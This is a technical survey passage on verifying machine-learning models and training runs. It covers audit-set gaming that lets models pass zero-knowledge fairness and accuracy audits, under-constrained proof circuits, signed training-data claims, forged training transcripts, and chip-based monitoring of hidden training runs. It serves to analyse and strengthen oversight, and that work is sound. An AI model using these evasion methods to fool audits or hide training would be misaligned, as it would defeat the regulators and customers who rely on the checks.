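Luck and colleagues built such models for six standard data sets, with audits of 500 or 1,000 cases. On a yes-or-no task, where random guessing would score about 50 percent, one model scored over 99 percent on the audit data and under 30 percent on fresh data from the same source. Fairness audits also failed, as the difference between the sexes in the rate of favourable decisions was close to 0 on the audit data and close to 100 percentage points on fresh data. A provider that knew only a small part of the audit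 data could still gain from the attack.

These results are for decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple questions. The evidence for neural networks is weaker. On employment data, a neural network averaged 88.8 percent in the audit and 69.8 percent on fresh data. Luck and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and they did not test language models.

Adding a proof of correct training does not prevent the attack, because the provider runs the agreed training algorithm on data it has chosen for the attack. Two standard statistical tests that compare the training data with the audit data did not detect it.

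Certificates of differentially private training can fail even though they don't use an audit data set. Such training adds noise so that the model reveals little about any one person. The certificate proves that the provider ran the right algorithm, but the privacy calculation also depends on an assumption about the training data, which a dishonest provider can violate.

### Nine published schemes

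Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. In three of the six, the provider chooses data that the certificate depends on. The other three do not specify when the provider first sees the test data, but their designers suggest using public data sets, which would make the schemes vulnerable. Nicolas Papernot, one of Luck's co-authors, also co-wrote two of the first three schemes.

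The remaining three schemes resist the attack in different ways. Daniel Kang and colleagues have the provider commit to the model before the client reveals the test set. *FairProof* (2024) issues a separate fairness certificate for each customer's query, so there is no audit set to learn in advance. However, it gives no assurance before the model is in use. OATH, the system in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), checks fairness on real queries during deployment, but its initial certification is still vulnerable if the provider chooses the data. Luck and colleagues add that the formal guarantees of all three cover only the test cases or queries already checked, not the population they came from.

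They also say they do not consider the earlier work "broken on a technical level". The commitments bind and the proofs are sound, but the published security definitions do not mention fresh data.

### Committing before the test exists

Their remedy changes the order of events:

1. The provider commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws n independent test cases at random from the population of interest and sends them to the provider.
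3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes on those cases.

The model cannot depend on the test, because the provider fixed the model before the test existed. Several of the vulnerable schemes need no new cryptography for this, since their existing proofs can serve as step 3.

The new security definition refers to the model's error rate on the whole population. Let t be the highest error rate the auditor will accept and δ a margin for sampling. The provider passes if the measured error is at most t + δ. An honest provider whose true error is at most t should nearly always pass, and a provider whose true error exceeds t + 2δ should nearly always fail. Luck and colleagues call this soundness "relaxed" because a finite sample cannot distinguish a model just below the limit from one just above it.

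The paper's definition requires an efficient procedure that can extract, from any provider that passes the audit, either the committed model with a true error of at most t + 2δ or two different openings of the commitment. The paper proves that this fails with probability at most κ + p, where κ is the error of the proof system and p is the chance that a bad model passes because the sample happened to suit it. The definition also requires that the provider cannot change the model after committing to it and that the audit reveals nothing about the model except that it passed.

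zkLLMPoT already follows this order, but its 127 bits apply only to the loss on the auditor's test sequences. A claim about the model's loss on text in general would need a sampling term as well.

### How many test cases an audit needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives the sampling term. If n cases are independent and each counts as right or wrong, the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by δ or more with probability at most

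2e^(−2nδ²).

To keep the chance of error below α with a margin of δ, the auditor needs n = ln(2/α)/(2δ²) cases. For a margin of one percentage point (δ = 0.01) and 95 percent confidence (α = 0.05), n is 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400. For the same margin and an error chance of 2^-128, the logarithm is 89.4 and n is about 447,000.

| Chance of error α | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 0.1 points |
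|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 4,600 | 18,400 | 1.8 million |
| 0.1 percent | 9,500 | 38,000 | 3.8 million |
| 2^-40 | 35,500 | 142,000 | 14 million |
| 2^-128 | 112,000 | 447,000 | 45 million |

Luck and colleagues suggest testing 10,000 cases for a margin of two percentage points, or 40,000 for a margin of one. Either keeps the chance that the measured error rate is off by more than the margin below 0.1 percent. With 40,000 cases and an error limit of 5 percent, the auditor would accept a measured error rate of up to 6 percent and could conclude that the true rate is at most 7 percent.

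In such an audit, the sampling error is much larger than the cryptographic error. A sampling error of 0.1 percent is about 2^-10, so if the proof system has an error of 2^-100, the total is still about 2^-10. Strengthening the proof system from 100 to 128 bits would make no noticeable difference. At 95 percent confidence, the audit as a whole has only about 4 bits of security, however strong the proof is.

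That may be enough if the provider gets one attempt. If it may submit new models until one passes, the auditor has to add up the chances of error over all attempts, and 20 attempts at 5 percent each leave no guarantee. The provider also must not generate the sample by hashing its own commitment, as in the Fiat–Shamir transform, because it could then retry in private. An auditor would need a sampling error anywhere near 2^-128 only if the provider could do this.

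Large samples take a long time to prove. At Sable's speed, with one 4,096-token proof per test case, one graphics processor would need about 20 days for 18,400 cases and almost 16 months for 447,000. Even the smaller audit would produce nearly as many proofs as the 19,000 that reveal all of a secret model's weights in that system.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds whatever the true accuracy is. Chernoff's sharper bound takes the error rate into account. It requires about 110,000 cases to guarantee that a model with 7 percent errors has at most a 2^-128 chance of showing an error rate of 6 percent or less.

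Other claims, such as one about the gap between two groups, need more cases. Luck and colleagues' bound for that gap depends on the size of the smaller group in the sample. With δ at 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, that group needs about 21,900 cases, so if it makes up a tenth of the population, the auditor needs about 219,000 in total. The result guarantees the gap only to within 4δ, or four percentage points.

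Rare failures are even harder to find. If a model behaves dangerously on one input in a million, a sample of 18,400 has less than a 2 percent chance of containing such an input. An auditor would need about three million cases for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. The accuracy certificate would be correct but poor evidence that the model is safe.

All these figures assume that the auditor's test data are new and come from the same population as the inputs the model will receive in use. The provider usually sees the test cases during the audit, so the auditor cannot reuse them. Luck and colleagues conclude that secure audits with public or reused test sets are unlikely. An auditor can collect new data each time, keep the data hidden with cryptography that requires more computation, or test continuously on users' queries. None of these options helps with differentially private training,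 where the provider has to supply the training data. Luck and colleagues leave that problem open.

### From the model to the circuit

A proof also covers only the computation that its circuit encodes, which may differ from the original model. Most models use floating-point numbers, while proof systems use whole numbers in a finite field, so developers multiply each value by a power of two and round it. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) treats the original model's behaviour and the rounded model's behaviour as two separate relations and defines a "fidelity error" between them. The proof establishes only the relation for the rounded model.

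NanoZK (Wang) rounds the values passed between layers to steps of about 0.00003. The scores that enter a softmax, which turns scores into proportions, are rounded to steps of about 0.0005 and must lie between −8 and 8. This rounding usually changes little, but if two candidate words have almost equal scores, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

Rounding once at the start isn't enough because, as *Bionetta* (2025) explains, the product of two rounded values has as many binary places as the two values combined. With 15 binary places per value, a product of 17 values has 255 binary places, which fills a 255-bit field, and larger results wrap around. An earlier tool, keras2circom, did not solve this problem for deep networks. Most systems scale the numbers down after each multiplication, which adds more rounding.

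Some designers include rounding in the claim. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) accepts each value if it lies within a stated tolerance, part of which covers rounding. This makes the claim accurate but allows a dishonest prover to move each value by up to the tolerance.

The difference matters more when the claim is itself a mathematical guarantee. *Certified but Private* (2026) sets out to prove in zero knowledge that a network is robust, meaning that small changes to an input cannot change the network's decision. It uses CROWN, which calculates how far the outputs can move and depends on exact real-number arithmetic to be correct. The proof shows only that a rounded version of CROWN's conditions holds. According to the paper's appendix, proving that even the rounded network is robust would require a further argument about numerical errors, "which we have not established". The rounded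 bounds differed from CROWN's by less than 10 percent on the networks tested, but this measurement is not a guarantee.

For ordinary audits, a simple solution is to test the rounded model and serve that same model to customers. A provider that serves Sable's integer-only model has no rounding difference to explain, but the assumption about the range of its weights is still unproved.

### Missing and redundant checks

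A circuit can also fail to encode even the rounded model. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how systems scale numbers down. Finite fields have no ordinary division with a remainder, so to divide v by B, the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the circuit must check that v = qB + r and that r is between 0 and B − 1.

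Suppose v is 100,000 and B is 16,384. The correct quotient is 6, with remainder 1,696. Without the check on r, a prover could claim a quotient of 1,000 and a remainder of −16,284,000, which also satisfies the equation. The next layer would then receive 1,000 instead of 6. The proof would be valid and its soundness error could be 2^-100, even though the model never produced the output. The quotient needs a range check too, because otherwise a prover could exploit the way numbers wrap around in the field.

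Such omissions occur in published code. Xue and colleagues describe circomlib-ml, a commonly cited library of circuits for machine learning, as "toy-level and under-constrained". One cause, according to *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026), is that programmers using circuit languages such as Circom write the computation and the constraints separately and have to keep them consistent. Tests with an honest prover do not reveal a missing constraint, just as they do not reveal the transcript errors that OtterSec found.

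Even when the source code is correct, a compiler can lose constraints. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports tests of four general-purpose toolchains, in which a program supplied false intermediate values and checked whether the toolchain accepted them. The tests found 13 bugs, seven of which could let a prover get a false statement accepted. One compiler left out constraints that came after a return statement. Developers have fixed six of those seven bugs.

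Machine-learning circuits also often contain redundant checks. Two widely used frameworks, ezkl and zkml, build each operation from a template that includes every check the operation might need on its own, even if a neighbouring operation already guarantees the same thing. Xue and colleagues wrote a tool that finds and removes these duplicates. On average, it removed 25.5 percent of the constraints and reduced proving time by a third. The largest reduction in constraints was 48.7 percent.

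Developers therefore have a good reason to delete checks, but it is easy to delete too many. Suppose a circuit requires that x + y = 10 and that both x and y lie between 0 and 10. Each range check follows from the equation and the other range check, so a developer can safely remove either one. Removing both would let a prover use x = −90 and y = 100. The tool avoids this by recording which remaining constraints justify each removal, and a proof assistant can verify that the smaller circuit accepts exactly the same values as the original. This does not show that the original was correct, so any check missing from the original is still missing.

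### Signed statements about training data

Many claims about a model are not about computations. For example, a developer may say that it had licences for all its training data. It can sign this claim, but the signature shows only who made the claim.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data through the weights and the deployment to each output. Each record contains a digest of the one before it. In the example for training data, the developer signs a Merkle root of 15 million documents. The same record has a field "all_licensed", set to true. Another field, "documents_flagged", gives the result of a search for poisoned documents (ones planted to corrupt the model) and is set to 0.

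Someone who has a document and its opening can check that the document is in the tree, but nobody can tell from a digest whether the developer had a licence or whether the search for poisoned documents was adequate. Sharif gives the tree 128 bits of collision resistance, which protects the list of documents but not the accuracy of the fields that record the licence and the search. The procedure for verifying the whole chain checks signatures and compares digests, so a field falsely set to "true" would pass every step.

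The links between the records are also the developer's own statements. The record for the weights refers to a training corpus because the developer put that corpus's digest there, but the developer could have trained on something else. A server could also run a cheaper model and sign its outputs with the digest of a better one. The draft has a field for a hardware attestation, a report by the processor on what it is running, which could make this harder, but the verification procedure doesn't check it.

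The tree is also little help to an author who wants to check that a book is absent from the corpus. The draft does not require the sorted order that would allow a short proof of absence. Even such a proof would not rule out a copy of the book with one changed character, because that copy would have a different digest.

Sharif's proposal is an individual Internet-Draft with no official standing. It is dated 31 March 2026, and its "Standards Track" label records the author's intention. The Internet Engineering Task Force says people should cite such drafts only as "work in progress". This one expired on 2 October 2026, apparently without a newer version. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a later individual draft, is more explicit about the limits of a signature. It describes its signed receipt for a model's output as evidence, "not an appraisal verdict", and requires a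 separate verifier to assess the platform that produced it.

Signed claims are still useful for accountability. A developer that signs "all_licensed" cannot easily deny having made the claim if a court or a journalist later finds an unlicensed book. The Merkle root also lets an auditor test the claim by asking the developer to open random positions in the tree and investigating the licences of those documents. If 299 random documents all have licences, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the corpus lacks them.

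One percent of this corpus is 150,000 documents. That much uncertainty may be acceptable when checking licences, but it is far too much when checking for poisoning. Sharif cites research suggesting that about 250 poisoned documents can compromise a model of any size. An auditor would have to open about 180,000 of the 15 million documents to have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one of those 250, and would then have to recognise it as poisoned.

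## What sampling, re-running and approximate matching prove about compute records

An auditor can sample a training run, just as they can sample a list of documents. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, and the auditor picks some intervals at random, repeats the training within them, and compares the results with the saved weights. This takes far less work than proving every step, but the auditor's confidence then depends on sampling odds, rounding errors, chips and inspectors as well as on a hash function. Even zkLLMPoT, the fully cryptographic alternative, proves only the finished model's loss and not the steps that led to it.

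### Chip logs and training transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check whether anyone has used a large number of data-centre chips to train a model that breaks agreed rules. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The verifier could be a national regulator or an international body. The scheme has seven steps:

1. A group of governments keeps a directory of who owns each AI chip.
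2. Firmware on each chip (its built-in control software) interrupts the chip at random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's examples. It copies the part of the model's weights that the chip holds to the developer's storage, and keeps a digest of this snapshot on the chip.
3. The developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the training data in order, the settings and random seeds, and full checkpoints at regular intervals. It sends the verifier digests of the transcript.
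4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored digests.
5. For each digest, the developer supplies the matching snapshot and the transcript of the run that produced it.
6. The verifier chooses some segments of the transcript, re-runs each from one checkpoint to the next, and checks that the results roughly agree.
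7. The verifier searches the transcript for violations, such as forbidden data or too much computation.

The last three steps run on isolated computers that both sides trust, so the developer does not have to hand over its data or weights. The snapshots in step 2 must come at random moments because a developer who knew the schedule could load false weights just before each one.

Only one part of the scheme depends on the security of a hash function:

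| What has to be true | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The directory lists every chip | Inspection of factories and shipments |
| The snapshots show what the chip was doing | Hardware: signed firmware and tamper-evident packaging |
| Nobody can change a snapshot or transcript later | Collision resistance |
| Inspectors reach a chip that took part in the run | Statistics |
| The re-run segments are typical of the rest | Statistics |
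| An honest re-run comes close enough to the checkpoint | Measured differences between chips |
| No false transcript passes the tests | An unsolved problem |

With SHA-256, collision resistance is the strongest part of the scheme, and the hardware is much weaker. Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can generally defeat its protections, so Shavit relies on inspectors to notice the damage afterwards.

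Inspectors need to check only a small fraction of a company's chips to detect a large run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 Nvidia H100s and secretly uses some of them for a run of 10^25 operations. This takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 3,800 chips for 30 days. If chips take a snapshot every ten days on average, each chip used in the run has a 95 percent chance of taking at least one in those 30 days. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.6 percent chance of holding a snapshot from the run, and inspecting 63 chips every 30 days gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one such snapshot. A snapshot from before the run reached the legal limit does not prove a violation, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit.

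### The odds of catching a false segment

The same arithmetic applies to re-running segments. Suppose a fraction f of a transcript's segments are false, and the verifier re-runs k segments that it chose at random after the developer committed to the transcript. Each check misses with probability 1 − f, so the verifier finds at least one false segment with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1 percent of the segments are false and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance that it finds no false segment is 0.99^300, or 4.9 percent, so it has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

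| False segments | Chance of escaping 300 checks | Checks for 95% detection | Checks to cut the chance of escape to 2^-128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 × 10^-14 | 29 | 843 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 299 | 8,828 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 | 88,700 |
| 1 in a run of 1,000,000 | 99.97% | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

The figures in the first three rows hold when the run has many more segments than the verifier checks. The number of checks needed then does not depend on the length of the run, and checking 300 of a million segments takes 0.03 percent of the original computation. In the last row, sampling saves almost nothing, because the verifier has to repeat nearly the whole run to find a single false segment.

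Sampling therefore works well against a developer who skips much of the training to save money, but badly against one who plants poisoned data, because the 250 poisoned documents that may be enough to compromise a model could all fit into one segment. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, accept that any efficient method will almost certainly miss a transcript that is false about only a few data points, and concentrate on larger deceptions.

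A 5 percent chance of escape may be low enough if the developer gets only one attempt and the penalty is severe. Shavit assumes a developer that cheats only if it expects to look compliant. But the verifier must make the random choice itself. If the developer could retry in private, as with the Fiat–Shamir transform, it would need only about 20 attempts on average to escape.

The formula also assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If re-running exposes only half of the false segments, the verifier needs about twice as many checks.

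### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains that different chips add up the thousands of products in a layer in different orders. Two honest runs on different chips therefore disagree in the last digits. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so the gap tends to grow.

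The verifier therefore has to compare the re-run weights with the checkpoint directly, and uses digests only to confirm that the developer has opened the checkpoints it committed to. In Choi and colleagues' version, the verifier divides the distance between the re-run weights and the checkpoint by the distance the weights moved during the segment, and accepts the segment if the result is below a set tolerance.

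The tolerance makes false alarms possible, and, like detections, they become more likely with each additional check. If an honest segment fails its check once in a thousand times, 300 checks will wrongly flag 26 percent of honest developers. With the 8,828 checks needed for 2^-128, almost every honest developer would fail at least one. A verifier can re-run a failed segment on the original type of chip before accusing anyone, but it can't reach cryptographic levels of certainty just by checking more segments.

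One published method achieves exact agreement by recording how the original chip rounded its results, so that another chip can reproduce them. Su and colleagues estimate that this method adds 4.75 times as much computation as their own tolerance-based system does, and needs about 1,150 times as much storage.

### Proof-of-learning and forged transcripts

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced re-running as a security tool in 2021, under the name proof-of-learning. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, reasoning that only the real trainer would have a transcript that leads to its weights. They aimed to stop forgers who used less computation than the original training.

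Fang and colleagues (2023), among others, reported that somebody could forge a transcript that passed the tests although the training it described had never taken place. A stronger hash function would not have helped, because the weakness was in the tests themselves.

Forgery is a bigger problem for a regulator than for an owner. A developer that has broken the rules already has the true transcript, which may help it write a false one, and it may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original training. To address this, Choi and colleagues proposed proof-of-training-data, which is meant to withstand any forger with a feasible amount of computation. Their approach requires that the verifier can detect checkpoints that did not come from the claimed data, and that the developer cannot find a second, legitimate-looking run that ends in the same weights.

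For the first part, the verifier relies on the fact that a model briefly does better on data it has just seen. The verifier compares the model's loss on a segment's data before and after that segment. If the developer skipped some of the data, fewer of the segment's examples show the expected improvement. This test needs only a small sample of the data, so the verifier can apply it to every segment and save the compute-heavy re-runs for suspicious ones. For the second part, the developer has to fix the random seed in advance, which also fixes the starting weights and data order.

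Choi and colleagues tested these methods on GPT-2 and on small models from the Pythia family. Their checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature, in some cases using as little as 1.3 percent of the original training computation. But they say the methods are "not provably robust". Two later groups found gaps in the memorisation test. Liu and Sharma report in *Training Witnesses* (2026) that it cannot reliably detect data that a developer added without declaring it. Su and colleagues found that their attack succeeded just as often with the test as without it, although they used a simplified version of the test.

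Shavit left the problem of forged transcripts open. He suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they cannot know what the chips' snapshots will contain. This is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where much of the data does not exist until the model generates it. He also suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. That could deter cheating, but nobody can calculate its security in bits, because cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the verifier's procedure.

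### OVIG: a tolerance measured on real chips

OVIG is for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. The provider saves the training state every s steps and posts a Merkle root of these states on a blockchain. The system then picks random intervals, and a committee re-runs them.

The committee compares gradients, meaning the direction and size of the next change to each weight, rather than the weights themselves. It computes them by running the same batch of data through the provider's weights and its own from the end of the interval. It then sorts the differences from smallest to largest and compares them with limits at about 23 points along that range, because a single overall distance could hide a large change to a few weights. To set the limits, Su and colleagues ran honest training on ten types of graphics processor, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and multiplied the largest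 differences they saw by three.

Su and colleagues tried four simple shortcuts: dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, calculating with less precision than promised and altering the input data. The limits caught every case, with differences averaging between about 700 and 2.4 million times the allowed amount.

In a harder test, an attacker who knew the limits pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as the limits allowed. Without any check, the attack changed 86 of 100 selected answers from Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, but with OVIG it changed none. Zero out of 100 is consistent with a true success rate of up to 3 percent, but the result is stronger because Su and colleagues had picked the answers that were easiest to change.

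The attack lasted only 100 steps, and the permitted changes moved the typical answer about 0.0014 percent of the way to the wrong one. If the movement added up at the same rate over a million steps, it would reach about 14 percent, which might be enough to change a close answer. Su and colleagues did not test this, and the effect might instead fade as honest training continues.

In tests of the distance check from proof-of-learning, the attack on Qwen3-4B failed when the verifier compared weights after every step. With 2,000 steps between checkpoints, the larger tolerance let the attack succeed every time. On ResNet-152, an image classifier, it succeeded 60 percent of the time even with a check after every step.

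Suppose a provider trains one part of Qwen3-4B, with about 25 million weights, for a million steps and saves a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. The run then has 500 intervals. If the committee re-runs 25 of them, the total computation rises by 14.3 percent and the provider stores about 46 gibibytes. One false interval escapes detection 95 percent of the time, and five all escape 77 percent of the time. To compensate, OVIG requires the provider to pay a deposit, about $493 in this example, which it loses if a check fails. The deposit has to grow with what the provider could gain by cheating, and a customer may not know how much a hidden flaw in its model is worth to somebody else.

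OVIG assumes that most of the committee is honest and that the limits suit the job. In most tests on new settings, the limits rejected at most 0.1 percent of honest intervals. But limits derived from a mathematics data set rejected 1.1 percent of honest intervals from a general data set. If such errors were independent, about 24 percent of honest providers would fail an audit of 25 intervals and lose their deposits.

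### Fingerprints that tolerate small differences

Full checkpoints take up a lot of space, so a short fingerprint that still matched when a re-run produced slightly different weights would be useful. Such a fingerprint cannot be collision resistant in the usual sense, because anyone could find a collision by changing the last digit of one weight.

The requirement is impossible to meet fully. If any two sufficiently close models had to have identical fingerprints, we could move from one model to any other in tiny steps without ever changing the fingerprint, so all models would share it. A designer must either let some close models have different fingerprints, as happens when two nearly equal numbers round in different directions, or compare fingerprints approximately. Users can then ask, at most, that nobody can find two *distant* models whose fingerprints match. Even this would not protect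 against harmful changes within the tolerance, such as those that passed the distance check in the OVIG experiments.

Liu and Sharma use a fingerprint of this kind in a system that records every update of a training run. They multiply each row of weights by a fixed matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers called a sketch. A program on the trainer's machine records sketches of the weights before and after each update, along with digests of the data and of the optimizer's internal state. The program also replays about 1 percent of the updates, chosen unpredictably, and signs the records in a chain.

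A sketch always misses some changes. If it reduces a row of 2,048 weights to 20 numbers, anyone can use linear algebra to find changes that leave all 20 the same. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change must affect at least 21 weights in the row. When the program replays an update, it therefore also compares one randomly chosen weight, which has a chance of being among those that changed. The probability that one false update escapes is at most about

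1 − p·G/W,

where p is the share of updates replayed, G is the smallest number of weights that an invisible change could affect, and W is the number of weights in the model.

This bound is weak. With p at 1 percent, it is never below 0.99 for one false update, even if the update changes every weight. For a change to 21 weights in a model of two billion, it is about 1 − 10^-10, which guarantees almost nothing. If a trainer makes 300 false updates, the bound falls to 0.049 at best, the same as for 300 checks of a transcript in which 1 percent of segments are false.

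The experiments went much better than the theorem requires. Random changes to the weights of a 100-million-parameter model almost always altered the sketch. Liu and Sharma also searched for changes that would affect the model's behaviour but not its sketch, and every result they plotted was detectable from the sketch. When they spread substitutions of training data evenly over the run, the system detected nearly all of those on the scale that poisoning attacks need, at 1 percent replay. If a trainer concentrated the substitutions in one or two updates, the chance of detection would be much lower, as the table above shows.

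The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the check has to work despite rounding differences when an outsider recomputes the sketch on another machine. The published procedure hashes the sketch, so a single different digit would change the hash. When Liu and Sharma searched for hidden changes, they instead compared the sketches directly, with a tolerance of about one part in 100,000. The theorem therefore covers a slightly different check from the one they tested.

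The system also depends on the replay program, which runs on a machine that the trainer controls. In the theoretical version, a zkVM proves that the program ran correctly. In the practical version, Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the trainer cannot alter it or extract its secrets. This assumption keeps the overhead low. For a two-billion-parameter model on two H100 chips, training takes at most 19 percent longer and uses at most 11 percent more memory. But the certificate is then only as secure as the disguise, which has no stated security level in bits.

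### Sampling within a single answer

The path test by Anchuri and colleagues applies sampling to inference by having the client check only one random path through the network. What the test shows depends on how the server cheats.

The test works well when the server runs a model that needs less compute and commits to that model's real intermediate values. Anchuri and colleagues prove this property, which they call other-model soundness, under two conditions. Models with different outputs must also differ widely in their intermediate values, and a random path must be likely to hit a difference. Both conditions are supported by measurements rather than proofs. In one experiment, they trained one copy of an image classifier to tell dogs from cats and another to tell dogs from squirrels, then compared the two on 3,522 pictures of dogs. Their intermediate values clearly differed, even though both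 had been trained to recognize dogs.

Full soundness would also cover a server that invents its intermediate values. Anchuri and colleagues tried three such attacks, and none escaped detection in millions of sampled paths. The attack closest to this case produced discrepancies of at least 0.031, so the client's rounding tolerance would have to be below that. They warn that stronger attacks may exist, and leave full soundness for language models as an open problem. If a server can confine its cheating to one value in a layer of 4,096, a client would need to check about 12,300 random paths to catch it with 95 percent probability.

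The main advantage of the path test is speed. Anchuri and colleagues report that it takes milliseconds, compared with the 15 minutes that zkLLM needs for a model with 13 billion parameters. Sable has since reduced the time for a full proof to about a minute and a half for a larger model, but that is still thousands of times slower than the path test. However, the path test reveals some of the weights and intermediate values to the client, so in its present form it does not suit a secret model.

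A client can avoid sampling if two servers answer the same query and at least one is honest. When the servers disagree, the client asks both for a value halfway through the calculation, keeps the half in which the disagreement began, and repeats this until a single step remains. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. But this works only if two honest servers produce identical numbers, which requires matching hardware or exact arithmetic.

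### Computation that nobody logged

A developer whose log has no errors can still train a second model on unlogged chips, and no digest will cover that training.

Designers can make omissions within a run detectable. Liu and Sharma require the weights at the start of each update to match those at the end of the previous one, and OVIG uses the end of each interval as the start of the next. If the developer removes a step from the middle, the records on either side of the gap no longer match. These checks can't detect the omission of an entire run, because nothing in the remaining records refers to it.

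Shavit therefore starts with the chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Under an international agreement, a consortium of governments would monitor production at each factory, perhaps with continuous video of key machines, and watch sales of chipmaking equipment for signs of new factories. It would track every chip through packaging and sale to its final owner. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Random inspections would check that owners still had the chips registered to them, and governments could look for undeclared data centres by other means.

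Countries might also split a forbidden run among several companies, so that each used only a small share of its chips. An international verifier would then have to sample from all the world's chips as a single pool. Shavit calculates that for ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10^25 operations with 90 percent probability would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

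However, the directory would have to be extremely accurate. By Shavit's figures, 314 H100s at full speed could complete a run of 10^25 operations in a year. In a world with ten million chips, that is about one chip in 32,000. If somebody gathered that many unlisted chips in one place, even inspecting every listed chip would not find the run.

Some chips would stay outside the system. Manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands by 2023, many without the security features the firmware needs. The same chips run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit knows of no simple way for the firmware to distinguish these jobs from training. Until someone finds one, owners would have to exempt some of their chips, and the verifier could vouch only for the rest.

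Once a forbidden training run is complete, its owner can copy the weights undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware. To stop a run before it finishes, inspectors have to set their threshold at a fraction of the legal limit and sample continuously. This requires more inspections because smaller runs use fewer chips.

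## How strong an attacker, and for how many years?

Even an inspection regime with its own chip directory needs digests and signatures. How strong they should be depends on how much computing power an attacker can use and how long the record has to last.

### What 80, 100 and 128 bits cost

The Bitcoin network is the largest hashing effort that outsiders can measure. Miners apply SHA-256 twice to one candidate block after another until a result falls below a target. They don't report their speed, but *What Is Hash Rate?* shows how to derive it from the difficulty, a public number that sets the target. In October 2026 the difficulty was about 1.406 × 10^14. A block takes on average 2^32 times that many hashes and 600 seconds, so the network computed about 10^21 hashes per second. Exame's *Dificuldade de minerar bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (2026) likewise puts the seven-day average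 just above 10^21.

| Trials | Time at 10^21 per second | Where the number occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 2^64 | 0.02 seconds | Birthday search on MD5 |
| 2^80 | 20 minutes | Birthday search on SHA-1 |
| 2^100 | 40 years | A common target for succinct proofs |
| 2^103.4 | 420 years | The point where Sable's theorem guarantees nothing |
| 2^128 | 11 billion years | Birthday search on SHA-256 |

An attacker's work can also be measured in electricity. Suppose a machine uses 15 joules per trillion hashes, which is typical of efficient mining hardware, and power costs $50 per megawatt-hour. Then the electricity for 2^80 hashes costs about $250,000. The electricity for 2^100 hashes costs about $260 billion and is roughly a sixth of what the world generates in a year. Computing 2^128 hashes would take tens of millions of years of the world's electricity output.

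The Bitcoin network's speed shows what an attacker with a similar budget could build, but nobody could rent the network itself for such an attack. Mining chips can only hash block headers, so they can't search for a collision between two checkpoints or forge a proof.

AI training is harder to compare with hashing because a training operation is one multiplication or addition of short numbers, on circuits designed for it, while one SHA-256 hash takes thousands of operations on 32-bit integers. Outside estimates for the largest training runs of 2025 came to somewhat less than 10^27 (about 2^90) arithmetic operations, and developers rarely publish figures for newer models. Bitcoin miners compute that many hashes in 12 days. By Shavit's figures, 10^27 operations would occupy H100 chips for about 11.5 million chip-days. If each chip could instead compute about ten billion hashes per second, the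 same chip-days would yield only about 2^73 hashes, giving an attacker a 2^-111 chance of finding a SHA-256 collision.

### How many bits are enough?

Teams that build succinct proofs have often settled for about 100 bits of security. The argument for 80 to 100 bits is that most forgers have little time or little to gain. For example, a cloud provider passing off a cheap model as an expensive one must forge the proof while the customer waits, and saves a few cents per answer. Customers who occasionally re-run a query elsewhere will also soon notice the substitution.

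The table gives upper limits on an attacker's chance of success. A "100-bit proof" here is one that an attacker who computes Q hashes can forge with probability at most Q·2^-100.

| Attacker | Hashes | 80-bit proof | 100-bit proof | 128-bit proof | SHA-256 collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 graphics cards for six hours | 2^57.6 | 2^-22 | 2^-42 | 2^-70 | 2^-142 |
| Bitcoin's speed for six hours | 2^84.2 | no guarantee | 2^-16 | 2^-44 | 2^-89 |
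| Bitcoin's speed for ten years | 2^98 | no guarantee | 2^-2 | 2^-30 | 2^-61 |

The cloud provider in the first row has only about a 1 in 5.6 million chance of forging even an 80-bit proof. A government that wants to hide a forbidden training run is closer to the last row. It could work for years on one forgery, and its chance of forging a 100-bit proof would be up to one in four. People who ask for 128 bits usually have in mind an attacker like this or a very large reward for forgery. The Ethereum Foundation requires 128 bits for its own proofs, and Kadianakis adds that standards bodies recommend the same level.

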